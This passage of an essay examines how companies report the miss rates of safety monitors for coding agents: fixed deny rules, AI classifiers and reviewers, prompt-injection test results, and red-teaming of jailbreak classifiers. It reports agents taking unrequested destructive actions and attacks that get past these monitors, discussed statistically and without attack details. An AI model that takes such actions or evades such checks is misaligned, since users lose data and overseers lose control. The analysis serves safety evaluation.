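If the cases themselves are related, the results have to be grouped one level higher, by what the cases share. Sharma and colleagues built many test actions from each of 97 tasks, so they calculated their intervals by resampling whole tasks. They also found that a quarter of each task's tests gave almost the same score as the full set. Trajectory Labs made ten attempts at each of 72 attack scenarios, and those 720 attempts are also not independent cases.

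With few cases or few groups, the formula above is as unreliable as the textbook one. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* offers a Bayesian alternative in which each group has its own success rate. The model jointly estimates an overall rate and how widely the group rates are scattered around it.

Repeated runs may also explain why Anthropic's 6.6% miss rate for the first stage doesn't match a whole number of its 52 cases. Anthropic doesn't mention repeated runs, though, and no whole number of misses over two to six complete runs, or over ten, comes to 6.6%. Seven runs would work (24 misses in 364 tries), but a few failed or excluded tries could also produce the figure. The interval should be based on 52 cases, however many times Anthropic ran them.

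### When the classifier changes

A recall figure applies only to the model, prompt, policy and inputs used to measure it. Anthropic's 17% miss rate comes from a classifier running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex's reviewer caught 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions when it ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking at a low reasoning setting. If either company switches to another model, its published figure will apply only to the old version.

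The new model may well be better, since more powerful models did better in OpenAI's own tests of the reviewer. But the size of the change is hard to predict, and noise can hide whether it is an improvement. When Sharma and colleagues replaced Sonnet 5 with the smaller Haiku 4.5 in four permission systems, three allowed more unneeded actions and one allowed fewer, though that decrease was no larger than the system's usual variation between runs. All four blocked more of the actions their tasks needed.

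A developer has to know how much the old version's verdicts vary between runs before attributing a difference to the new version. When Sharma and colleagues tested whether rewording the tasks changed the scores, they also reran the original wording. For one system, the rerun changed the score more than the rewording did.

Developers can avoid some unexpected changes by pinning the version, which means requesting a specific dated release instead of a general name that the provider can redirect to a newer model. But *Agent Skills in the Wild* warns that providers may update a model's weights without changing its version identifier. A pinned version can also become unavailable. Ayyagari planned to compare two releases of Gemini Pro, but the cloud platform withdrew the older one during the study.

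When the model, prompt or policy changes, the developer should rerun the whole classifier test set several times, including the harmless cases. If the old version is still available, running both versions and comparing them case by case measures the change more precisely than comparing their totals. The results for the fixed rules still hold as long as nobody has edited the rules.

A new agent model requires new tests even if the classifier stays the same. The dangerous cases in a test set like Anthropic's come from mistakes that earlier agents made, and a newer agent may make different ones.

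A developer could detect silent changes by running a small set of cases every day that the classifier has blocked in every previous run. If it suddenly allows several of them, something has probably changed. Cases whose verdicts already vary between runs are no use for this.

### Don't fixed rules drift too?

A rule's code can stay the same while the commands it has to catch change. A deny rule that covers every current way of deleting a remote branch will miss a new one that a later version of git introduces. Anthropic acknowledges a similar problem with its list of allow rules that are too broad for auto mode, writing that "any list will inevitably be incomplete". The same command can also have a different effect later. For example, "npm test" runs whatever test script the project defines, so a harmless allow rule for it may become dangerous after someone edits the script.

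The recall of fixed rules in actual use can therefore fall even if nobody changes them, so their recall figure needs a date, just as a classifier's does. The rules' verdicts on the old test commands still stand, so to update the figure the developer only has to add new commands and check that the old labels still apply. After a change to the classifier, any of its old verdicts may be different, so the developer has to run all the old commands again.

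Rules are also easier to preserve. For the Pillow scans, a frozen copy of the rule base was enough to reproduce every match. The ten scans also used the same model and settings, but they still reported different bugs.

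## Leaving the classifier out of the headline figure

Since the fixed rules give the same results on every run and the classifier doesn't, a developer might count only what the rules catch in the headline figure. The report would then give the classifier's recall separately, with its own test set and confidence interval.

*AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) comes close to this practice. It presents an open-source tool that checks an agent's actions before they run, using 170 fixed rules and an optional judge, a language model that acts as the classifier. The headline accuracy is 95.0% on 300 test actions with the judge switched off. Yang reports the rules and judge together in a separate row of a results table, where accuracy falls to 88.0%. Yang departs from the practice described above by using accuracy instead of recall for the headline and giving no interval for the row with the judge.

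A headline figure should exclude a classifier's catches. Other people should be able to check the figure and get the same number, but a classifier may give the same case a different verdict tomorrow. Many readers will also take the figure as a promise about what the product stops, and nobody can promise in advance that a classifier will catch something. Willison distrusts AI-based protection against prompt injection because it is "non-deterministic by nature", and he wants his coding agents in a sandbox by default.

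### Does the argument hold?

A figure can be reproducible even if some of the verdicts behind it change from run to run. Two polling firms can interview different people and still get results that agree within their margins of error. A classifier's recall, reported with an interval, could in principle be reproduced in the same way.

In practice, a model's results often change between runs. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested fixed rules and several judge models on 1,119 labelled agent actions. Two runs were recorded as using the same version of Claude Sonnet, but their test set-ups differed. Of the same 379 harmless actions, the model raised false alarms on 6 in one run and 76 in the other. The model name can also be wrong. When Yang requested Claude Opus 5, the service answered 50 of 112 batches with the older Opus 4.8, and for 36 of those batches the only sign was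 a response field that many evaluators would never log.

A classifier's figure is much harder to reproduce than a rule's, but a reproducible figure isn't necessarily fair. Yang's first paper mentions four extra rules that match made-up domain names in the test set, such as evil.com. Loading them raises accuracy from 95.0% to 97.0%, and would do so on every run. Yang left them out of the headline figure because they would be useless in a real deployment.

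There is less evidence that readers take headline figures as guarantees. The Japanese trade site ITmedia's *「危険コマンド停止率、AIは89％、人間だと14％」 Claude Codeが「自動モード」をデフォルトにした理由* reduced Anthropic's evaluation of auto mode to two numbers in its title, the share of dangerous commands stopped by AI (89%) and by humans (14%). Help Net Security's *Anthropic to put AI in charge of reviewing Claude Code actions* (2026) repeated both numbers but added that auto mode does not eliminate risk. These articles show that headline figures get separated from their qualifications, but they don't show that readers take the figures as guarantees. A figure for the rules alone would lose its qualifications just as easily.

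Fixed rules give the same results each time they are run on the same benchmark, but those results don't guarantee a similar miss rate on a new project. In Yang's study of stacked layers, the rules missed 6.2% of the dangerous actions in the benchmark used to tune them, and 6.1% in a second set whose misses had prompted new rules. They missed 52.9% in a third set, which covered cloud services and other areas the rules weren't written for.

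If a classifier can't overturn a fixed rule's rejection, its mistakes can't undo what the rule catches. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a system that works this way, in which a mechanical rejection always overrides a model's approval. The whole system therefore catches at least as many of the tested cases as the rules do alone.

Codex's sandbox doesn't meet this condition, because the reviewer can let a stopped command run, as it did for 713 of the 720 requests in OpenAI's snapshot. A developer who credited all the sandbox's stops to fixed rules would count as blocked actions that went ahead a few seconds later. Claude Code's deny rules meet the condition, because the classifier can't lift them.

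The argument therefore supports publishing the number of cases the rules catch as a separate minimum. It doesn't show that this minimum should come first in the report, or which set of cases it should be divided by.

### Three headlines from the same hundred cases

"We left the classifier out" can describe two calculations. Removing the classifier's catches from the numerator lowers the figure, while removing the cases that only a classifier could catch from the denominator raises it.

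Suppose a test set has 100 dangerous cases, all of which reach a layer able to stop them. The fixed rules address 60 of these and catch 57. The other 40 need judgement, and the classifier catches 28 of them. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the classifier also lets through the three that the rules missed. The developer could then publish any of these:

| Headline | Calculation | What it measures | Qualifier it needs |
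|---:|---|---|---|
| 95% | 57/60 | How well the rules do on the cases they address | "On 60 of the 100 dangerous cases" |
| 57% | 57/100 | What the rules stop without help | "With the classifier not counted" |
| 85% | 85/100 | What the two layers stop together | The mix of cases, the classifier's version and an interval |

All three figures need a qualifier, but the 95% is the most misleading without one. Readers will think that 5 in 100 dangerous actions get through, when the number in this test is 15 in 100. If the 57% appears without its qualifier, they will underestimate the product.

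Adding "classifier not included" to the 95% figure makes it more misleading. Readers would expect the full system to stop more than 95%, but it stops 85%. The same phrase is accurate next to the 57% figure, because the classifier does add to that one.

The 85% is also uncertain because the classifier's recall is uncertain. The classifier caught 28 of 40 cases, which gives a 95% Wilson interval for its recall of about 55% to 82%. If we hold the mix of cases and the rules' 57 catches fixed, recall for the whole system is between 79% and 90%.

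#### Who decides what the rules address?

The 95% depends on how the cases are sorted. A developer who sorts them after seeing the results may decide that the three missed cases needed judgement all along. Moving all three would change the headline figure to 57 out of 57. The cases therefore have to be sorted before the test, preferably by someone who doesn't maintain the rules.

An honest attempt to sort rules can still overstate coverage. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) examined how many of the security instructions that developers write in CLAUDE.md, the project file that Claude Code reads for guidance, could be enforced by the product's built-in controls. An automated classifier put the share at 16.6%, but two annotators who labelled a sample of 180 without seeing the classifier's answers supported a considerably lower share. The classifier repeatedly counted an instruction as covered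 because a permission rule could block a command, file path or domain in it, even where the rule couldn't express the full condition. For example, no permission pattern can enforce "never commit secrets", because that requires inspecting the content of a commit.

The 16.6% is a share of written instructions, not of dangerous cases, so it may not carry over to a test set. But it suggests how far apart the two rule-only headline figures could be. If the rules addressed 17 of the 100 cases and caught 16, the developer could report catching 94% of the cases the rules addressed or 16% of all cases.

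A developer can also shrink the denominator without removing any cases, by testing only on the kind of material the rules were written for. In Yang's study of stacked layers, the rules had a recall of about 94%, 94% and 47% on the three sets. A developer who published only one of the 94% figures would leave out the set where the rules did worst, without having to declare the exclusion.

### Denominators in published figures

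Trębacz and colleagues published five results for Codex's Auto-review, each counted over something different:

| Result | Figure | Counted over |
|---|---:|---|
| Approval rate, escalated actions | 99.1% | Real requests to go beyond the sandbox |
| Approval rate, all actions | 99.93% | Those requests plus everything that ran inside the sandbox |
| Overeagerness recall | 90.3% | Synthetic cases of unintended data transfer, weakened security and irreversible operations |
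| Prompt-injection recall | 99.3% | Synthetic attacks in three categories |
| MonitoringBench (hard) recall | 96.1% | Whole trajectories, meaning sequences of actions |

The two highest usability figures, 99.1% and 99.93%, are approval rates, not recalls. A reviewer that approved everything would score 100% on both. The second figure is higher because it also counts actions inside the sandbox as approved. If OpenAI enlarged the sandbox, that figure would rise without any change in the reviewer.

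Trębacz and colleagues measured the approval rate against requests that users had approved, so the remaining 0.9% is roughly how often the reviewer disagreed with users. Some of those disagreements are false blocks. Others may be cases where a user clicked "approve" out of habit and the reviewer was right.

#### A footnote worth nine points

The 99.3% for prompt injection covers remote code execution, secret exfiltration and external upload. In a footnote, Trębacz and colleagues report 90.2% over all the attack categories, which also include destructive deletions and data tampering. The miss rate is therefore 0.7% for the first three categories and 9.8% for all of them.

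According to the footnote, the reviewer allowed most of the missed cases because they weren't serious enough, and the researchers often agreed. That is plausible in a synthetic test set, where a generated "attack" may only delete a temporary file. But if a case isn't dangerous under the policy, the remedy is to relabel that case. Dropping the whole category also removes the serious deletions in it, along with any the reviewer missed for worse reasons.

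OpenAI doesn't give the number of cases in each category, so readers can't work out recall on the omitted categories. The reviewer would have stopped about 54% of the cases in those categories if they made up a fifth of the total, and 81% if they made up half. Stopping deletions is also one of the main reasons users want such a reviewer, and OpenAI lists destructive actions among those Auto-review is designed to block.

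Trębacz and colleagues named the three categories beside the figure and linked to the footnote from there. Vaughan (2026), in *When Policies Change Probabilities*, a blog post about configuring Codex, lists "99.3% prompt injection recall" without mentioning the categories. A developer who wants people to keep a qualification when they copy a figure probably has to put it in the figure's name, as in "recall on three attack types".

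The MonitoringBench figure counts a trajectory as caught if the reviewer would reject any action in it, whether or not that action is the harmful one. Long trajectories therefore give the reviewer many chances to get credit for rejecting a harmless action. If a reviewer wrongly rejected 1% of harmless actions at random, it would reject at least one action in about 39% of trajectories with 50 harmless steps (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). OpenAI's reviewer may well be rejecting the right actions, but we can't confirm that from the 96.1% figure.

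#### Harm among flagged sessions

The comparison of real sessions in Anthropic's August 2026 announcement depends even more on its denominator. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety pipeline had flagged, 6.3% of the manually approved ones and 2.4% of the auto mode ones contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested. Harm counted as serious if it scored at least 7 on a severity scale from 0 to 10, a level that includes deleting rows from a production database. All the sessions came from accounts that had agreed to the use of their data.

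Both shares depend on what else the pipeline flags. Suppose it flags 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions. Out of 100,000 sessions of each kind, the flagged sessions with serious harm would number 63 for manual approval (1,000 × 6.3%) and 72 for auto mode (3,000 × 2.4%). Manual approval would have fewer such sessions, despite its higher share, whenever the pipeline flags auto mode sessions more than about 2.6 times as often as manual ones.

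Nobody outside Anthropic knows the flagging rates. They could plausibly differ, since Anthropic says auto mode lets tasks run longer without interruption, and a longer session gives the pipeline more actions to flag. Neither figure includes harmful sessions that the pipeline missed. Anthropic found the same gap at every severity level it tested, but all those comparisons use the same denominator.

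Anthropic claims in a heading that auto mode "prevents more harmful actions" and clearly states the restriction to flagged sessions in the text below it. Help Net Security mentioned the flagged sessions but then described manual approval as "more than twice as likely" to result in harmful actions, which would be a claim about all sessions. ITmedia kept the restriction in the body of its article.

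#### Cases that nobody could score

Some exclusions are unavoidable. When Sharma and colleagues tested auto mode, they instructed the agent to propose each action and recorded the verdict. The agent never proposed some of the actions, so there was no verdict to score for those. The researchers disclose that auto mode therefore had a smaller test set than the other systems.

Such gaps can still bias a result. Yang ran one set of 598 risky shell snippets, but a platform filter blocked every response from one judge for 40 of them, so the comparison uses the other 558. Yang warns that the missing cases aren't random, and the filter may well have removed some of the most alarming ones.

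### What the exclusion hides

One objection to a rule-only headline is that it understates how well the system protects people. In Yang's study of stacked layers, the rules missed 75 of 560 dangerous actions and one of the judges missed 59, but only 7 got past both. The headline for the rules alone would be 86.6%, while the pair stopped 98.8%, counting an escalation to a person as a stop in both figures. A product with no deny rules would have a headline of zero, even if its classifier were excellent.

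A headline figure that covers only the rules can be defended as a minimum, and it is fair to careful readers, who will also see the classifier's result. But developers will try to improve the headline figure, and improving the rules' own score may do nothing for users. Yang tested an additional pack of cloud rules that cut the rules' miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, counting escalations as misses. All four judges already caught every dangerous action that the pack newly stopped in the cloud set. Across the whole test, the pack stopped nothing that had got past any combination of three judges.

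A headline accuracy figure can also hide a classifier's benefit. When Yang added the judge to the first version of AgentTrust, the miss rate fell from 5.4% to 0.8%, or from seven dangerous actions to one, but accuracy dropped by seven points, or 21 more wrong verdicts. Yang attributes the drop to the test having more safe actions than dangerous ones, but the numbers are almost equal, 133 and 129. False alarms on safe actions rose by only about nine, so at least 12 of the 21 must come from the remaining 38 actions, where the correct verdict was a warning and the judge gave a stricter one. Those errors may annoy users, but they don't let dangerous actions through.

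#### False blocks and delays

Leaving the classifier out also hides how many legitimate actions it blocks. *Parallax* (2026) describes a security system for agents that combines fixed checks with a classifier and a model-based evaluator. The test used 50 legitimate actions, such as installing packages and writing files. In the default configuration, which bypasses the classifier for the kinds of action it tends to misjudge, the system blocked none of the 50. With the classifier active for every action, the system blocked 18. The classifier wrongly blocked 14 of these, and the evaluator wrongly blocked the other 4.

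The fixed checks blocked no legitimate action in either configuration. A report that covered only these checks would give a false-block rate of 0% for a system that stops more than a third of ordinary work.

A headline figure can hide delays in the same way. AgentTrust's rules take a median of 1.72 milliseconds per action on the 300-action benchmark, and the rules with the judge take 1,461. On the larger benchmark of 630 actions, the median with the judge is only 8.6 milliseconds, because the rules block about half of the actions outright and blocked actions never go to the judge. Those that do go to the judge take about 1.6 seconds on average. In daily use, where nearly all actions are harmless, most would have to wait for the judge.

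Wu and colleagues measured longer delays for an AI approver that reads only text. The median review took 3.3 seconds, and one in twenty took more than 11.4 seconds. With reports from their sandbox, the median was about the same, but only one in twenty took more than 6.4 seconds.

This objection has no good reply if the report gives false blocks and delays only for the rules. A developer may have reason not to promise what the classifier catches, but users still experience its false blocks and delays. The report should always give the false-block rate and delay for the product as it runs, even when the headline recall leaves out the classifier.

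#### An unmeasured layer

A developer whose headline figure doesn't depend on the classifier also has less reason to measure it. The classifier could get worse from one release to the next without affecting any number that people quote.

The practice defined at the start of this section rules this out, because it requires the classifier's recall to be reported separately, with its test set and interval. Yang at least published the results with the judge, so readers can see that the judge raised the false alarm rate from 2.3% to 9.0%. If a developer omits the classifier from the headline figure and has no separate result for it, the report shouldn't claim that the classifier adds protection, because nothing supports that claim.

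### An end-to-end headline with a breakdown

The alternative is to lead with end-to-end recall and place each layer's results next to it, as prodnull's *Evaluation Results*, from a small open-source security project for coding agents, does. The combined system caught 80.5% of 185 attacks. It blocked 3.8% of 234 harmless samples and raised warnings on another 18.4%, so it interfered with 22.2% of them.

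The project also explains which layers account for the result. One caught 80% of attacks that truncate or fragment text, and another caught all attacks that were rephrased to hide their meaning. These recalls are limited in the same way as the 95% in the 100-case example, because each covers only the attacks that the layer is good at. The project gives no interval for the combined figure, but with 185 attacks it would run from about 74% to 86%.

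Yang argues for this approach by saying that a layer's own accuracy doesn't predict what it adds to the others. In the test with the four judges, Yang took each combination of three and counted the dangerous actions that got past it. Over the four combinations, the fixed rules caught a total of 86 of these actions, and the judge left out caught 22. That judge was about as accurate alone as the rules were, but it tended to miss what the other judges missed.

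An end-to-end headline figure needs a definition of what counts as a catch. The layers in Yang's study could allow an action, warn about it, block it or ask for human review. One judge asked for review on 47 of the 560 dangerous actions. It missed 1.4% if a review counts as a catch, which made it the best of the four judges, but an unremarkable 9.8% if it doesn't. Five of Yang's conclusions changed with this definition, and counting reviews as catches always favoured the judge that asked for them most often. Counting them makes sense only if a person will be there to answer them, and Anthropic's study of testers suggests that person may approve the action anyway.

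#### When each is better

Whether to leave the classifier out of the headline figure depends mainly on which configuration people run. In the first version of AgentTrust, the judge was optional and off by default, so a headline figure without it described the product most users would get. A month later, Yang's second *AgentTrust* paper (2026) made the judge a core part of the system and let it override the rules' verdict only when its confidence was high. On 630 test actions, the miss rate fell from 6.1% to 0.9% while the false-alarm rate stayed at 2.1%. Yang rightly included the judge in the main results of the second paper.

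A rule-only figure is also better for a security team that wants to know what would still be blocked if the classifier were unavailable or an attacker had learned to fool it. The team might be deciding whether deny rules and a sandbox are enough to keep an agent away from a production database. The figure has to include every dangerous case in the denominator, as the 57% does, and count only the blocks that a classifier can't override. The 95% is useful to the people who maintain the rules, because they can use a drop to detect a broken pattern, but it is a poor headline for a product that faces all 100 cases.

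End-to-end recall is the better headline figure for a product like Claude Code in auto mode, where the classifier is on by default and many of the dangers depend on what the user meant. Someone choosing between two such products wants to know what each would stop in normal use. Recall from the rules alone can go directly below the headline as a minimum, for readers who don't trust the classifier.

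## What a claim of catching everything would need

A recall of 100% looks like the one headline figure that needs no qualifier. If an evaluation turned up no misses, there seems to be nothing left to break down by layer, and many readers will conclude that the product catches everything. But "no misses" can mean three different things:

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| No misses on this test set | The labelled cases and a log of the verdicts |
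| No misses among cases of this kind | A random sample of such cases, which can only put an upper limit on the miss rate |
| No misses at all | A proof, or a test of every case that could occur |

Anyone with the cases and the log can check a claim that everything in a test set was caught. For a classifier, that claim covers only the recorded run, since the same cases could get different verdicts in another run.

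A claim that a layer catches every case of some kind, such as every force-push the user didn't ask for, includes cases nobody tested. To support it, the evaluator has to define the kind and sample from it at random. Even then, the sample can't show that the miss rate is zero. A layer that misses 1% of cases has a 37% chance of stopping all 100 cases in a random sample (0.99¹⁰⁰).

A claim of "no misses at all" also covers commands for tools that don't exist yet and attacks that nobody has invented. A test can't include those, so no number of catches can prove the claim, though a single miss would disprove it.

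### The rule of three

A test without misses still allows a calculation of how high the miss rate could be. Let *p* be the true miss rate and *n* the number of independent dangerous cases. The probability that the layer stops all of them is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which shrinks as *p* grows. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which this probability has fallen to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives

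*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. It is slightly too high for small tests and very accurate for large ones:

| Cases, none missed | Exact upper limit | 3/*n* |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 72 | 4.1% | 4.2% |
| 720 | 0.42% | 0.42% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.10% |

The Wilson formula gives a somewhat higher limit, 3.84/(*n* + 3.84), mainly because it is two-sided.

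A developer who wants to claim a miss rate below 0.1% therefore needs to test the layer on about 3,000 independent dangerous cases without a miss. If the layer misses one, the developer needs about 4,700 cases. Anthropic had 52 real overeager actions, so even if its classifier had caught all of them, the true miss rate could have been as high as 5.6%.

The limit for ten cases also applies to ten independent runs of a single case. If a classifier blocks the same action in all ten runs, its chance of allowing that action on the next run could still be as high as 26%.

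### No successes in 720 attempts

The Trajectory Labs test of July 2026 is the best-known clean result for a coding agent. None of its 720 prompt-injection attempts, ten in each of 72 scenarios, succeeded against any of the three Claude models in auto mode.

If all 720 attempts were independent, the upper limit on the success rate for each model is about 0.4%. But ten attempts at one scenario use the same attack, so they will tend to succeed or fail together. If they always do, the test contains only 72 independent cases and the limit is about 4%. In between, the effective number of cases is

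720 / (1 + 9ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between attempts at the same scenario. At ρ = 0.5 that comes to 131 cases and a limit of about 2.3%. Since no attempt succeeded, the results in auto mode give no way to estimate ρ, and the cautious choice is 4%. Adding up the three models doesn't help much either, because all of them faced the same 72 scenarios.

Both limits apply only to attacks of the kind tested. Trajectory Labs kept the scenarios hidden from Anthropic, so Anthropic could not have tuned to them, but it optimised the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, which isn't one of the three models. Neither limit covers an attacker who can practise on the current model, which is probably a harder case.

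The result is also weak evidence about the classifier, because the average success rate with permission checks off was only 0.09%, already below the 0.4% limit. If auto mode had stopped nothing and the attempts were independent, there would still have been about a one-in-seven chance of seeing zero successes across all three models.

Trajectory Labs tested both companies' agents with its own browser integration, which left out the safeguards in Anthropic's and OpenAI's browser extensions. Anthropic similarly asks readers to treat the results as "a measurement of the underlying model" and not of every safeguard a deployment might have. It also still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

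Anthropic published a claim about a test set and gave the number of scenarios and attempts. Cat Wu of Anthropic went further at a conference in July, telling the audience that "we've pretty much mitigated every attack", though she then compared the risk with that of an average human reviewer. Willison, who was on stage with her, quoted the remark when the results came out and asked for more independent confirmation.

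*Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, 27 August 2026) reports that the security researcher Johann Rehberger found an attack on auto mode that he says works 80% of the time. This doesn't contradict the 0 out of 720, because the attack wasn't one of the 72 scenarios. But if the attack works at all, auto mode does not stop every attack.

It also shows why the limit based on scenarios is safer to quote. Suppose Trajectory Labs had included Rehberger's attack as a 73rd scenario and eight of the ten attempts had succeeded. The overall success rate would have been 8 out of 730, or 1.1%, which is well above the 0.4% limit but well below the 4% limit based on scenarios. Rehberger was looking for a weakness, though, so his attack is not a random sample.

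### When red-teamers find nothing

In red-teaming, people or programs deliberately try to break a system. The rule of three doesn't apply to it, because red-teamers don't sample cases at random. They learn from each failed attempt and try again. A red-team exercise that finds nothing is evidence about how much effort a successful attack takes, so a report of the result should include how much effort the red-teamers spent.

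*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports results for Anthropic's classifiers that stop Claude from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic paid bounties to red-teamers, who tried to find a single strategy that would get detailed answers to eight forbidden questions. A language model graded each answer by how many checklist items it contained, and an answer counted if it scored at least half as high as one from an unguarded model.

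Red-teamers spent about 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts on the final system. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that no attack got answers to all eight questions "comparable in detail to an undefended model".

That wording is careful, but readers could still take too much from it. "Comparable in detail" means half the checklist score. The red-teamers also found one "high-risk vulnerability", which the researchers define as an attack that succeeds on more than five of the eight questions. Elsewhere, the researchers define a universal jailbreak as a strategy that works on a majority of the target questions, and this attack meets that definition. So "no universal jailbreak" is true here only if "universal" means all eight.

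The paper has results for three earlier designs, which help to judge how much the clean result is worth:

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attacks that worked on all eight questions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Separate classifiers for prompt and response | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Final system | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

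The final system has the lowest rate of high-risk vulnerabilities per attempt, but it also had the fewest attempts. At the oldest system's rates, 198,000 attempts would have produced an average of 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities, and one or none about 12% of the time. They would also have produced an average of 1.1 attacks that worked on all eight questions, and none about a third of the time. These figures are rough because successive attempts by one person aren't independent, and the questions and bounties changed. The final system is probably stronger than the oldest one, but the zero in the last column is weak evidence of that.

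The two-stage version best shows why "none found" does not mean "none exist". Its red-teamers in the bounty programme made nearly three times as many attempts as those on the final system and found no attack that worked on all eight questions. But Cunningham and colleagues add in a footnote that experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for this version, with substantial effort and automated tools.

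Red-teaming of Codex gave a clearer result. Trębacz and colleagues report that both automated and human red-teamers found cases where Auto-review could be misled into approving commands.

### Cases where the missing part was the denominator

Long before coding agents existed, people believed or advertised that some detection systems caught nearly everything. The cases below differ in how much anyone was at fault, but in each one somebody lacked a count of what the system had missed, or a test on the material it would face in use.

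#### Lawyers searching for documents, 1985

In *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System*, Blair and Maron (1985) tested STAIRS, an IBM program that searched the full text of documents for words and combinations of words. The collection held just under 40,000 documents for the defence in a large corporate lawsuit. The lawyers found 20% of the relevant documents while believing they had found at least 75%.

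Two of the defence lawyers wrote 51 requests for information, and two paralegals turned them into searches. The lawyers read the results and could ask for as many further searches as they liked. A request was finished only when the lawyer stated in writing that the searches had found more than 75% of the relevant documents.

Blair and Maron looked for relevant documents the searches had missed. Fewer than 2% of the documents were relevant to most requests, so random samples of the whole collection would have had to be very large. They sampled only the parts of the collection where they expected to find relevant documents, and mixed these samples with ordinary results so the lawyers judging them would not know which documents were which. They did not count relevant documents elsewhere, so the 20% is an upper estimate. Across the 40 requests they scored, recall ranged from 2.8% to 78.7%, and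 only one search reached the 75% the lawyers had required.

Blair and Maron tested whether the lawyers, who saw only the retrieved documents, were mistaking precision for recall. Precision was higher for the requests that the lawyers accepted without revision (85.4%, compared with 79% overall), but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

The missing denominator was the number of relevant documents in the whole collection, including those no search had retrieved. Blair and Maron's explanation for the low recall also applies to deny rules. Full-text search works only if the searcher can foresee the exact words in the relevant documents, much as whoever writes a deny rule has to foresee how an agent will write a command.

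#### Facebook's proactive rate, 2017 to 2021

Facebook began publishing a "proactive rate" for hate speech with figures for the last quarter of 2017. Meta's *Proactive rate*, a help page from Facebook's parent company, defines it as

proactive rate = content removed or otherwise acted on before any user reported it / all content acted on

The rate rose from 23.6% in late 2017 to about 95% three years later, according to Facebook's *Measuring Our Progress Combating Hate Speech* (2020). By October 2021 it was over 97%.

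Readers can easily mistake this rate for recall. Suppose users post 2,000 hateful messages and the company removes 100 of them, 97 before anyone complains. The proactive rate is 97%, but recall is 5%. If the users who reported the other three messages stop reporting, the company removes only 97 messages. The proactive rate rises to 100% while recall falls to 4.85%. Meta acknowledges on its page that the rate doesn't reflect violations the company failed to detect, and that it can fall when user reporting improves.

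Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, mixed up the denominators in testimony to the US Senate in 2020. He described progress from about 20% "of the hate speech on the service" to about 94% "of the hate speech we end up taking down" (*Rosen Transcript Following Questioning of Facebook, Twitter, and Google CEOs*, from Senator Rosen's office). Both figures were presumably shares of what Facebook removed, but a listener would hear a rise from a fifth of all hate speech to nearly all of it. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021), in an account of a Washington Post investigation, gave another version, in which Facebook removes 94% of the hate speech it finds.

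Most people wanted to know what share of hate speech Facebook acts on, and its own researchers had estimated this. CBS News' *Whistleblower* quotes a 2021 internal study estimating that Facebook may act on "as little as 3-5% of hate". It's unclear what this is a percentage of. According to Gizmodo Australia, which cites the Wall Street Journal, the posts that automated systems removed accounted for 3–5% of the views of hate speech, not 3–5% of the posts. Either way, the denominator includes hate speech that stayed up.

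After the leak, Guy Rosen, then Facebook's vice-president of integrity, defended the company's record in *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook* (Rosen, 2021). He conceded that the proactive rate "doesn't tell us what we are missing" and argued that people should judge Facebook by prevalence instead. Prevalence is the share of all content views that are views of hate speech, and it was about 0.05%. He also pointed out that when Facebook isn't confident enough to remove a doubtful post, it shows the post to fewer people, which a count of removals doesn't include.

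This is a reasonable defence, because prevalence counts what the company missed and measures what users see. But prevalence, like accuracy, is not recall. Both are dominated by harmless content, and prevalence would also fall if people posted less hate speech, so a prevalence of 0.05% is compatible with any recall.

#### Evolv's weapon scanners, 2024

Evolv sells scanners that people walk through without emptying their pockets. In November 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission accused the company of falsely advertising that the scanners would detect all weapons and ignore harmless items. According to the complaint, a scanner failed to detect a seven-inch knife that someone then used to stab a student in October 2022. School officials raised the sensitivity, and the false-alarm rate rose to 50%.

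One missed knife disproves the claim of detecting "all weapons", but it doesn't give a miss rate. Nobody at a school entrance knows how many weapons went through without an alarm, just as a team that reviews only blocked actions finds no misses. The claim needed a test with known numbers of weapons and harmless items, run at one sensitivity setting. Otherwise, a company can report its detection rate from a strict setting and its false-alarm rate from a lenient one.

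Evolv advertised a test by an outside body, the National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security. Ferguson (2024), in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, summarises the complaint's allegation that Evolv called the tester "fully independent" without disclosing that the company had helped design the experiment and worked with the centre to remove negative information from the report.

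The case ended in a settlement, the FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), so no court ruled on whether the allegations were true. The order bars Evolv from misrepresenting its detection and false-alarm rates and lets some schools cancel their contracts. Evolv (2024) replied that the inquiry concerned "past marketing language" and that the FTC had not challenged the fundamental effectiveness of its technology. That is consistent with the FTC's description of its complaint, because the dispute was about what Evolv claimed, and a scanner can be useful without detecting every weapon.

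#### Workado's text detector, 2025

Workado sold a tool that judges whether a person or an AI wrote a text. It advertised 98% accuracy across all types of AI-written text. The FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025) describes the complaint, which alleges that the model behind the tool was trained to classify only academic writing, while customers mostly submitted marketing copy. On AI-written text that wasn't academic, the tool was right about 53% of the time.

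Workado claimed a figure below 100%, but it made the same mistake of extending a result from one kind of case to all kinds. It lacked a test on the sort of text that customers would submit.

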